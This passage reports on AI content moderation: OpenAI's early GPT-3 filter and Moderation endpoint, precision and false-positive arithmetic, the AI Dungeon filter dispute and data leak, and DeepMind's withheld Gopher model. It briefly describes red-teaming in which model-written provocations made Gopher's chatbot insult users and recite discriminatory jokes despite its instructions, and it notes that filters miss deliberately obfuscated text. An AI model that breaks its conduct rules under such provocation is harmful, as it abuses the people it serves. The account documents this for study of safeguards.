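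Customers also had to check the probability that the filter gave to a label of 2. The API returned each label's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. A 2 was accepted only if its log-probability was greater than −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.701. Otherwise the software used whichever of 0 and 1 was more likely. For example, if the filter gave a text a probability of 0.60 for label 2, 0.30 for label 1 and 0.10 for label 0, the 2 was rejected and the text counted as sensitive, label 1. OpenAI's sample code, which robgon-art (2021) copied in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, also treated any token other than 0, 1 or 2 as unsafe.

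OpenAI said that it had built the filter to err on the side of caution, which produced more false positives (harmless texts flagged as harmful). The threshold removed only some of them. In the forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a developer had asked GPT-3 for a list of animals. The list started with bee, mouse and duck and ended with a confused remark about Japanese. The filter labelled it 2 (unsafe) with a log-probability of −0.35437, which is a probability of 0.7016. This was just above the threshold of 0.7012, so the unsafe label stood.

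People in the thread then disagreed about which side of the threshold meant that a text was unsafe. A participant called joey told the developer that the list was fine because −0.35437 was just above −0.355. Another participant converted the numbers into probabilities and correctly replied that the opposite was true, since a log-probability closer to zero means that the filter is more confident that the text is unsafe. Joey was apparently the same person who had answered for OpenAI in another thread, *How does the content filter work?*. A product that followed joey's reading would have shown users the texts that the filter was most confident were unsafe and held back those it was less confident about.

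OpenAI listed the filter's other weaknesses in its documentation. The filter was less reliable on fiction, poetry, computer code and oddly formatted text, and it did not cover events after 2019. Customers could not fine-tune it for their own products. The weakness on fiction was a particular problem because so many people used GPT-3 to write it, and a rushed filter later caused trouble in the text game AI Dungeon. The filter also used a single scale for very different content. A score of 2 could mean a swear word or a call for murder, and a customer who objected only to calls for murder had no way to tell them apart.

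In November 2021 OpenAI was testing filters for specific categories with some customers. The following March it admitted that classifying individual outputs reliably was difficult. It had found that existing academic test sets often helped little. Some covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias in occupations, others put everything under "toxicity", and their prompts did not resemble what customers wrote. OpenAI therefore built its own classifiers and test data.

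### Eight scores instead of one label

OpenAI announced the Moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022 in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Customers could use it for free on text from OpenAI's own API, but OpenAI did not support its use on text from elsewhere. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built the classifier, in far more detail than OpenAI ever published about its review of applications.

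The paper divides undesired text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have several levels of severity. For example, a neutral mention of an ethnic group is acceptable, and so is a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. A derogatory stereotype is undesired, and a call for violence against the group is at the most severe level. Medical and educational writing about sex is acceptable, while sexual content involving minors is at the most severe level. These levels let a customer treat a threat differently from an insult, and they helped the people who labelled the training examples agree with one another.

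The classifier gives each text eight scores, one for each of the five broad categories and one each for the most severe level of sexual content, hate and violence. A text can score highly in several categories at once, as a threat against an ethnic group would for hate and violence. OpenAI left harassment out of the public version at first because it was still working on that category. The classifier is a small GPT model. Such a model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer normally uses to calculate how likely each possible next token is. Markov and colleagues replaced that layer with eight small networks called heads, each of which reduces the list to 256 numbers and then to a single score. They found that the categories interfered with one another less with separate heads than with one larger network that had eight outputs.

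### Where the training examples came from

The labellers needed precise instructions, because vague ones left them to rely on their own judgement, and the resulting inconsistent labels were harder for the model to learn from. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. To check the labels in each category, its auditors took 10 texts that a labeller had marked as undesired and 10 that the model had scored above 50%. The first set helped them find texts wrongly marked as undesired, and the second helped them find harmful texts that the labeller had missed. They did not rely on how often a labeller and an auditor agreed, because someone who marked every text as free of self-harm would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

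To find the remaining labelling errors, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels in the other half. Auditors reviewed a sample of the cases where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, the labellers went through all the disagreements again.

Harmful text was rare, so picking examples at random would have wasted most of the labellers' time. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose the examples for training the next. It took a large random sample of customers' traffic, masked personal information and scored the texts with its latest classifier. It then sent the labellers a mixture of random texts, high-scoring texts and texts scoring close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

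Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection. They started both methods with 6,000 labelled examples from public sources. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 texts from live traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts that active learning selected were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or about 37 and two texts in a batch of 2,000.

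Besides restricting access, API gating lets a company learn from what people ask its model, including misuse. A company that only publishes weights does not see these requests. Customers give up some privacy as a result. OpenAI says that it gets consent from all customers whose data it uses to train its moderation models and that they can opt out.

For some categories the team had almost no real examples, so it used GPT-3 to write some. One template asked for a forum post about self-harm and filled in details such as the narrator's age, when it happened and a word that had to appear, so that the posts would not all sound alike. Later the team gave GPT-3 a few real examples to imitate and had people label the results. When the team added twice as many machine-written examples as it had real ones, without checking their labels, the classifier got worse.

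Invented examples also helped reduce bias. An early version of the classifier had confidently labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that the classifier would learn that neither the group nor the insult was hateful without the other. Adding 69,000 such examples improved its score for hate on live traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

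Public datasets were of limited use because they consist mostly of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's customers sent long prompts containing several examples. To make the classifier rely less on features found in only one source, the team trained a second network, called a critic, alongside it. The critic gives each text a number and is trained to make the average for public texts as different as possible from the average for live traffic, while the classifier is trained to represent texts in a way that keeps the two averages close. When the team had labels only for public data, this technique raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. After the team added 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic, the score was 0.621 without the technique and 0.632 with it, so most of the improvement came from the live examples.

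### Precision, recall and the comparison with Perspective

Those scores measure the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Improving one tends to lower the other. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 texts are harmful. With a strict cutoff, a classifier might flag five texts, all of them harmful, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. With a looser cutoff, it might flag 30 texts, nine of them harmful, which raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 30%.

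Plotting precision against recall at every possible cutoff produces a curve. The area under it is 1 for a classifier that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. A classifier that scores texts at random gets an area roughly equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set, which would be 0.01 here. Because the area depends on how common harmful text is, results from different test sets are hard to compare.

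Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that detects toxic comments. An asterisk marks tests in which the two systems' categories matched only approximately.

| Test set and category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set, hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's public test set, violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum), hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |
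| TweetEval (tweets), hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| TweetEval, offensive language* | 0.792 | 0.702 |
| Jigsaw comments, hate against a group | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| Jigsaw comments, insults | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw comments, threats* | 0.749 | 0.614 |
| Jigsaw comments, obscenity* | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Jigsaw comments, toxicity* | 0.977 | 0.930 |

Each system did best on data from its own developer. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on the test set that OpenAI had labelled, and Perspective scored higher in four of the five comparisons on Jigsaw's comments, even though OpenAI had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data. Differing definitions of harm partly explain this, since OpenAI had no category for toxicity or obscenity. The tests of hate on Stormfront and TweetEval are the fairest, because neither dataset was in OpenAI's training data, and OpenAI's classifier led there by a small margin. A customer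 choosing between the two systems would have done better to compare their definitions of harm with its own than to rely on these scores.

The classifier performed worse on live traffic in some categories. The next table gives the scores of a version that the team trained on public, synthetic and real examples with the help of the critic.

| Category | Share of live traffic | Score on live traffic |
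|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.939 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.936 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.818 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.854 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.633 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.533 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.632 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.482 |

The classifier was weak on self-harm and graphic violence, which are both rare. Rarity alone can't explain the weak scores, because threatening hate was the rarest category and scored 0.854, while harassment was more common and scored worst. How much of the harm is visible in the text itself probably matters too. A call to kill the members of some group is easy to recognise, but whether a rude message is harassment depends on who sends it to whom and how often.

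### Why most flags can be wrong

As with the detector for GPT-2's text, even a good filter produces many false positives when its target is rare. At the 0.09% rate found in the random sample, 90 of every 100,000 texts in OpenAI's traffic would concern self-harm. A filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other texts would catch 81 and wrongly flag about 999. Only 7.5% of its roughly 1,080 flags would be correct. The filter's two rates are illustrative, not measurements of OpenAI's system.

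The paper also gives a lower figure for self-harm, 0.04% of a sample of users' prompts. At that rate, only about 3.5% of the same filter's flags would be right. Reducing false positives helps much more than improving recall. In the first example, catching all 90 cases would raise the share of correct flags only to 8.3%, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless texts instead of 1% would raise it to about 45%.

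Whether 7.5% precision is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It greatly helps a person looking for users in distress, who can read 1,080 texts instead of 100,000. But a program that blocks every flagged text would turn away about 12 harmless requests for each harmful one. If OpenAI cancelled an account after a single flag, it would mostly punish innocent customers. In March 2021 the API produced the equivalent of about 30 million 150-word passages a day, so a 1% false positive rate would give 300,000 wrong flags a day, too many for staff to read.

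Customers disagreed about what counted as a mistake. In the forum thread *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a developer named vaibhav.garg called it a regression that the new endpoint had let through a crude insult the old filter had labelled 2. Another developer, ruby_coder, considered it an improvement, because such language is common on television and the endpoint was not "a nanny for adults". Someone suggested ignoring the endpoint's verdict and setting a lower cutoff, but that could not work for swearing, because the endpoint had no category for profanity and so none of the scores were high. Both developers had a point, since a homework helper for children and a tool for writing crime novels need different filters.

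### What the filter could not catch

Markov and colleagues reported several weaknesses in their classifier. It poorly handled misspellings and text written to confuse it, and people determined to get harmful text past a filter can often do so. Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it on those languages. The word "gay" could raise a text's score for hate, and "her" could raise its score for sexual content. The invented examples had reduced this bias but not removed it, so the filter could wrongly flag people discussing their own lives more often than others. The categories also reflected a mostly American view of what is harmful.

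The classifier may need very little of a text to give it a high score. In one test, the team removed words from training examples one at a time for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or above. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. The team estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were indeed unsafe, but fragments that short contain little information about why someone wrote the full text.

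Better training would not fully solve this problem, because a filter receives only the passage, not the reason someone wants it. A novelist, a researcher and a bully can all ask for the same threatening letter. The paper's example is "I will kill you", which counts as violence although it may be a line from a story. Quotations and medical texts can pass if the passage makes the context clear, but it often does not.

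Text that looks harmless is a bigger gap. The rules that OpenAI published in November 2021 also prohibited spam, deception, political campaigning and malware, but the Moderation endpoint had no category for any of these. Such uses can be hard to recognize from the text alone. An advertisement for fake medicine reads much like one for real medicine, and a propagandist's post may be a polite opinion that becomes a problem only when it is posted under 500 invented identities. The endpoint therefore did little about disinformation, which was OpenAI's main worry when it opened the API, or about the medical spam it had found. To detect those, OpenAI needed to look at accounts and patterns of use.

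### Classifiers since 2023

In September 2024 OpenAI rebuilt the Moderation endpoint on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The endpoint can now check images in some categories, and it has two new categories for advice on committing crimes, one of them for violent crimes. In a test of 40 languages, the new model beat the old one in 98% of them, and its test score for Telugu was 6.4 times as high. OpenAI also calibrated the endpoint's scores, so a score of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of texts with that score break the rules.

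The September 2024 model was still in use in 2026, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives its results on what appears to be the same public test set as in 2022. The area under the curve rose from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment, from 0.737 to 0.875 for violence, and slightly, from 0.807 to 0.841, for self-harm. Despite two years of progress in language models, detection of hate did not noticeably improve, going from 0.797 to 0.790 for hate and from 0.727 to 0.711 for threatening hate. Some of the definitions may have changed in between, so small differences mean little.

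OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, now recommends treating scores as signals and not as automatic decisions to block. In one of its examples, a still from a war film gets a violence score of 0.86. A model's refusal to help with something harmful can also trigger a flag, because the refusal mentions the harmful thing. Customers can request the scores together with a model's answer, but this does not stop the model from writing the answer, and the customer has to check the scores before showing it to anyone. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* only recommends using the endpoint, and mentions that customers may want to build their own filter.

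Other companies use similar tools. Microsoft sorts text on its AI service into four categories, each with four levels of severity. Anthropic says its filters produce both false positives and false negatives, and it may temporarily make them more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. This policy makes sense because a flag is more likely to be correct when more of a user's requests are harmful. If a tenth of them are harmful, the filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be right about 91% of the time when it flags one, which leaves room to lower the cutoff.

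A larger change is that some classifiers now take a written policy as input. With the older kind, a company that changed its policy had to collect new examples of violations and retrain the classifier (Fortune, 2025). By August 2023 OpenAI was using GPT-4 to label text according to a written policy, and *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. In October 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models for the same purpose (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI, 2025). The homework helper and the crime-writing tool can now use the same classifier with different instructions.

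Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) presented a small classifier of this type, from the company Zentropi, in *CoPE*. They trained it on the same texts under contradictory policies, some strict and some permissive, so that it could not succeed by guessing what people usually find offensive. They then compared its error rates with those of GPT-4o and two free classifiers, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The table gives precision, then recall.

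| Type of harm | CoPE | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% / 93% | 97% / 78% | 88% / 64% | 68% / 98% |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% | 95% / 72% | 100% / 43% | 96% / 76% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% | 84% / 93% | 65% / 84% | 69% / 89% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 100% / 17% | not reported | 49% / 55% |

Harassment was again the hardest category. GPT-4o was right every time it flagged a text as harassment, but it missed 83% of the cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out LlamaGuard 3's poor result because the model was not built to detect harassment. The results come from Zentropi's own tests, in English only, and none of the other models was the newest in its line by December 2025. On Ethos, an outside hate speech test, CoPE lost most of its lead. It did as well as GPT-4o overall, and the two free classifiers did nearly as well.

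Precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic, even though these figures are much higher than the 7.5% in the earlier example. Suppose that half of the self-harm test consisted of violations. CoPE's 83% precision and 93% recall would then imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless texts. If it did the same on traffic in which only 0.09% of texts concern self-harm, fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. It would surely do better in practice, because most requests have nothing to do with self-harm, while a test set contains many harmless texts that resemble violations. But only measurements on live traffic would show how much better.

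A classifier that is given the rules still cannot determine what a user intends. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out policies that required guessing an author's intentions or checking whether a claim was true, because people could not apply them consistently enough to produce reliable training data. Such policies cover much fraud and disinformation.

OpenAI also runs classifiers that its customers cannot switch off. Since GPT-5, it has sorted requests by risk, with a focus on suspicious biological and chemical activity. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Waiting for repeated flags is sensible because single flags are often wrong, but an honest biology company may keep triggering the same false alarm.

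The newer checks also address cases where an honest customer has dishonest users. A customer can attach to each request a code that identifies the user without revealing their name. OpenAI can then delay that user's answers while it runs further checks, or block the user without affecting anyone else's access. This works only if the customer stops blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI also cannot currently unblock an individual code, which is harsh on anyone it blocks by mistake.

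OpenAI has similar checks for computer security and, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, may temporarily limit access to its most capable models in this field while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules. OpenAI's guide to the GPT-5 checks describes the penalties in detail but gives no error rates, so customers cannot tell how often the checks stop legitimate work. Those who need less restricted answers for beneficial work in the life sciences can apply to a special access programme, and OpenAI can ask them what the work is for.

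## AI Dungeon: enforcement against an approved customer

In April 2021 OpenAI demanded changes to AI Dungeon, a text game it had approved and advertised, because some players were using it to make GPT-3 write stories that sexualised children. The game's developer, Latitude, was a Utah startup with about 20 employees. OpenAI could cut off Latitude's access under its termination rules, so Latitude had to act quickly, and its first attempt caused problems for many players who had done nothing wrong.

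### A game with an open text box

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, wrote the first version of AI Dungeon for a programming contest in spring 2019. The player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November, Walton fine-tuned it on stories copied from ChooseYourStory, a website for interactive fiction. By February 2020 the game had more than a million players, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. OpenAI had no control over this version. Transferring the model file cost $50,000 in three days, so fans helped Walton share it directly between users, who could then run the game on their own computers.

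Latitude became OpenAI's customer when it adopted GPT-3. OpenAI gave it early access, and the two companies spent several weeks fine-tuning a GPT-3 model on data from the game, as Latitude announced at the time. Subscribers got the new model in the summer of 2020. OpenAI's marketing presented AI Dungeon as an example of what its technology could do. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most customers to use its filters but exempted Latitude. The exemption was surprising because AI Dungeon was the kind of open-ended application that OpenAI's reviewers trusted least, with more than 20,000 people a day able to type whatever they liked and read whatever the model wrote.

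Within days of the December 2019 launch, players complained that the game brought up sexual themes unprompted, and in the following months some posted that it wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode and banned players when it learned they had generated such scenes. But in February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the company mainly wanted to help players avoid content they disliked and had no intention of policing their stories.

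OpenAI says it discovered the problem in April 2021, about nine months after the game began using GPT-3. It used a new monitoring system, so the delay reflects the earlier lack of suitable monitoring more than the new system's speed. Still, OpenAI could have learned of the risk from the game's forums before it granted access.

### Two accounts of the demand

OpenAI said the monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI then asked Latitude to take immediate action. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one."

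Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* (2023) gives a different version. Latitude says it noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI about them. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit them, a decision Latitude agreed with. Latitude could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It chose to build its own, and believed OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

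Both companies may be right about who found the stories. Latitude was describing published ones, while OpenAI could also monitor private ones as they passed through its API. Their accounts of the rules are harder to reconcile. Utah Business reported that the content already violated OpenAI's terms of service, whereas Latitude says that OpenAI prohibited it only after their conversation. OpenAI later admitted that unclear policies had slowed its response to some misuse, which fits Latitude's version, but OpenAI did not mention AI Dungeon. Latitude was trying to win back players when it wrote its account and had a reason to spread the blame.

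The companies also described the filter differently. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in May 2021 that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. Latitude apparently used both filters, because by August it was negotiating over what should happen when a player triggered OpenAI's.

### The rushed filter

Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April without telling players, some of whom saw the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." The next day it explained that it was testing a system to block sexual content involving minors, and promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

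The filter made obvious mistakes. Players reported that it flagged an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swear word, and had blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye in another story. Other players posted examples it should have caught but missed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes Latitude's first response as a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms. A blocklist can detect an age or a word for a child, but it can't determine whether the sentence is about a person or a computer.

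Latitude made these mistakes more serious for players by linking the filter to their accounts. The first version banned people automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of the bans were wrong. Staff also read flagged stories, including private ones. Moderators were supposed to stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but they could read the player's other stories if it looked right. Walton said at the time that people looked at stories in very few cases. Two years later, Latitude said that it had needed to read stories manually to comply with OpenAI's requirements.

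Many players accepted the ban on sexual content involving children but did not want strangers reading their private fiction. One man used the game to explore fantasies that his wife did not share. Another player used it to deal with having been sexually assaulted as a child. That player's stories probably resembled the prohibited content more than most players' did, so the filter made moderators more likely to read them.

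Because Latitude's filter was so inaccurate, banning people without reading their stories would punish more innocent players, while checking every flag would expose more private writing. Latitude could have avoided much of this dilemma by blocking the offending passage and leaving the account alone. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 within about three weeks. Latitude ended manual reading in August 2021.

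### Text the players had not written

Players then found that Latitude's fine-tuning data contained unsafe material. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. On further review, it concluded that the OpenAI base model it had fine-tuned also contained unsafe data. The game could therefore produce prohibited content that a player had not asked for, and Latitude acknowledged that some players had lost their accounts over text the model had generated.

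The game's design probably made such bans more likely. To keep a story coherent, the software sent the model the last eight exchanges along with each new action, so a passage the model had written became part of the player's next request. A filter that checks the whole request cannot distinguish the player's text from the model's unless the software marks it. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt described players being banned for submitting text that the game had just generated. Latitude admitted that such bans happened, and the comment suggests how they came about.

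Latitude's claim about the base model is harder to check. Latitude does not explain how it reached this conclusion, and an API customer normally has to judge a model by its output because it cannot inspect the training data. In March 2022 OpenAI said that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. This makes Latitude's claim more plausible but does not confirm it, because OpenAI was talking about toxic text in general.

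API gating also limited what Latitude could do about the problem. It could clean its own data, but only OpenAI could retrain the base model or change the training data for the next one. Latitude still had to meet OpenAI's deadline and deal with the players.

### The leak through a labelling contractor

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 clippings from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. It traced them to a company called Taskup, which it had never hired. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* says it then asked OpenAI, which investigated and found that its data-labelling vendor had subcontracted work to Taskup. A single Taskup contractor had posted the clippings. The contractor's job was to label text to help OpenAI better detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared some of the game's data for this purpose without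 Latitude's knowledge or permission.

A private story could pass from Latitude to OpenAI, then to OpenAI's vendor, and then to Taskup's contractor, though the player had dealt only with Latitude. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor after the leak, but it could not retrieve what the contractor had already posted.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it, but Latitude thought a player might have typed real names and places into a story. Removing such details automatically is difficult in fiction, where a real person's name looks like a character's. The masking that OpenAI later used for its Moderation endpoint reduces this risk but probably cannot eliminate it.

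The contractor was reading stories to help train a classifier, so ending human review at Latitude would not have prevented the leak. Better classifiers can reduce how many private texts people need to read later, but somebody usually has to read examples first. For rare and disturbing content, those examples are likely to be among the most sensitive texts a company holds.

Latitude was late in telling players that their writing had leaked. Its lawyers had advised it to finish reporting to European data-protection authorities first, advice Latitude later called a mistake. OpenAI also had to approve all of Latitude's communications at the time, and approval took longer than Latitude wanted. This requirement gave OpenAI power over when Latitude could tell its own users about the leak.

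People often confuse this leak with a security flaw that April, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's monitoring. Someone used the flaw to access Latitude's systems between 15 and 19 April, then reported it. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* says that the company fixed the flaw promptly and knows of nobody else who exploited it. The person downloaded several hundred thousand adventures, and 31% of the 188,000 they analysed contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. The flaw exposed far more text than the Taskup leak, but the person who found it claimed to have deleted the data, while the contractor put players' writing on a public website.

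### Where the players and the game went

In mid-August 2021 Latitude announced a compromise with OpenAI. When a player's request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Those models were slower, but players could continue their stories with fewer false flags. Latitude still prohibited sexual content involving children, but its models could write the adult and violent scenes it allowed even when OpenAI's filter flagged them.

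Some players had already left for NovelAI, a new storytelling service built on GPT-Neo, an open model outside OpenAI's control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's group on the chat service Discord grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before NovelAI had released even an early test version. CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing, later reported that the service had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers. CoreWeave advertised NovelAI's encryption, full privacy and "infinite freedom".

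These figures do not show how much prohibited content moved to NovelAI. Some of its users may never have played AI Dungeon, and many who switched were probably angry about false flags and moderators reading their stories. But anyone who wanted to write what OpenAI had banned could switch too, and OpenAI would no longer see their requests. Estimating how much the ban reduced such writing would require knowing how many players had been producing it and what they did afterwards. Latitude would not tell Wired how many adventures contained sexual content of any kind.

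Latitude changed its main supplier in early 2022, when it moved the game to AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, according to *AI Dungeon's Synthetic Story and Pictures Released on Steam Gaming Platform*. AI21, which had an obvious interest in presenting the move as a success, said in *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) that OpenAI's policy on violence had interfered with the swords and fights that an adventure game needs. It also said that Latitude wanted to save money, and helped the company move from its largest model to one about a tenth of the size. OpenAI's rules gave Latitude a reason to leave, but the cost of running the game might have persuaded it to look elsewhere anyway.

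OpenAI could impose its terms because it was Latitude's only supplier of language models. Latitude has since avoided depending on a single company. It tried an OpenAI model again, GPT-4 Turbo, in February 2024, according to its *AI Models and Change Log*. But by mid-2026, its *AI Models and their Differences* listed none from OpenAI and mostly versions of Mistral, Llama, DeepSeek, GLM and Gemma, all open-weight models. If a supplier now threatened to cut off the game, Latitude could switch models much more easily than in 2021.

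### Who should police the players

Latitude now tries to control what the model writes instead of punishing players. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* says that the company never moderates unpublished single-player stories. The game generates several possible replies to each action and shows one that passes its filter. If none passes, the player sees an explanation and can try something else, with no penalty and no human review. A false positive therefore inconveniences the player only briefly, and nobody loses an account because of text the model wrote. But Latitude cannot stop someone who keeps trying to get prohibited content past the filter.

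OpenAI still expects its customers to act against users who try to generate or upload sexual abuse material involving children. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that OpenAI notifies developers about these users so that the developers can ban them. If a developer does not stop a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the developer. This gives honest developers a chance to fix the problem before they lose access. OpenAI's staff review content only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse.

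The user codes that OpenAI now recommends also make it easier to act against one player without cutting off a whole game. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to plan safeguards early, before a product becomes too complex to add them easily. Latitude would have benefited from that advice in 2020, when OpenAI was exempting it from filters. Latitude now promises never to penalise private play, but that promise would be hard to keep if OpenAI became its main supplier again and asked it to ban a player.

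## Gopher: a model kept inside the company

Only people inside DeepMind could use its language model Gopher, so Gopher had no customers and DeepMind avoided disputes like the one over AI Dungeon. The model had 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind built it and includes a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose and performance. The card lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users and contains the statement "We will not make this model available publicly."

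Gopher never had a public API, unlike GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1. When DeepMind announced the model, a user on OpenAI's forum wrote in the thread *Language Modelling at Scale* that they were not sure whether an API would follow. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, reported that DeepMind had no plans to sell access and quoted its vice-president of research as saying, "That's not the focus right now."

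### A year between training and announcement

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 on 4,096 of Google's processors for 920 hours, or about 38 days. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced it in *Language modelling at scale* on 8 December 2021. Until then, Gopher was at the most closed end of Solaiman's scale of releases, where outsiders do not know that a finished model exists.

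DeepMind's silence about Gopher left outsiders with an outdated picture of what language models could do. MMLU, a common test, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and human experts would score an estimated 89.8%. In September 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher, which DeepMind had finished training nine months before these forecasts, scored 60.0%.

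Keeping a model secret avoids encouraging others to copy it, as GPT-2's announcement had encouraged students to do, but it also leaves people without a warning. It is also unclear whether DeepMind waited for safety reasons. Testing and writing probably took up much of the year, but computing time did not, because all of Gopher's evaluations together used less than 1% as much computing as its training.

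By December 2021 a model of this size was no longer surprising. AI21 was selling access to Jurassic-1, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced a model with 530 billion parameters. Withholding a language model, a scandal less than three years earlier, now drew little comment too. Clark had helped OpenAI defend its decision to hold back GPT-2, but when he described Gopher in *Import AI 277* as DeepMind's response to GPT-3, he did not comment on DeepMind's decision to withhold a model almost 190 times as large as GPT-2.

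### Why DeepMind wanted to add safeguards later

DeepMind had a safety reason for building Gopher. Rae and colleagues argue that people will need language to tell advanced AI systems what they want, and the systems will need it to explain what they are doing. Some proposals for supervising such systems, such as having two models debate while a person judges, require models that can follow a human argument. But they also warn that language models could do significant harm, and they discuss when developers should address those harms.

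They think that developers have to tackle some harms during the main training run, such as leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages. Many others, they argue, are better handled downstream, meaning after that run. The tools include fine-tuning, monitoring, staged release and rules for particular uses. They give three reasons:

- **Speed.** A company can rarely afford to train such a large model, so a mistake made in training may last until the next one. It can change a filter or fine-tune the model much sooner.
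- **Dependence on the application.** A chatbot should not insult people, but a translation program has to translate an insult accurately.
- **Several roles for one model.** The same model can write text and judge whether text is harmful. As a writer it should avoid abuse, and as a judge it has to know abuse well.

Rae and colleagues caution that whether developers can handle a particular harm downstream is an empirical question, and that if later fixes fail, the problem stays in the model until somebody trains a new one.

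Their own experiments give some support to both the argument and the caveat. To turn Gopher into a chatbot, they began each conversation with a prompt that included instructions to be respectful, polite and inclusive. Without the prompt, larger models gave more toxic replies to toxic text. Adding these few paragraphs of instructions stopped toxicity from rising with model size, a problem that would have been very expensive to train away. But when DeepMind researchers had Gopher write questions designed to provoke the chatbot, the chatbot recited discriminatory jokes and insulted the user, sometimes after mentioning the instruction it was about to break. So the prompt helped against ordinary rudeness but failed against deliberate attacks, which a company should expect once it opens a model to the public.

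This reasoning explains why DeepMind did not try to make Gopher safe during training, but not why the company kept the model private. Staged release requires outside users, and a company learns most from monitoring when outsiders are using its model. The model card comes closer, since it warns against building applications on Gopher without further work on safety and fairness. Rae and colleagues had started that work but left most of it for the future. They also accepted some responsibility for safeguards wherever Gopher was deployed, which suggests they had not ruled out using it in products.

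### Toxic text in the training data

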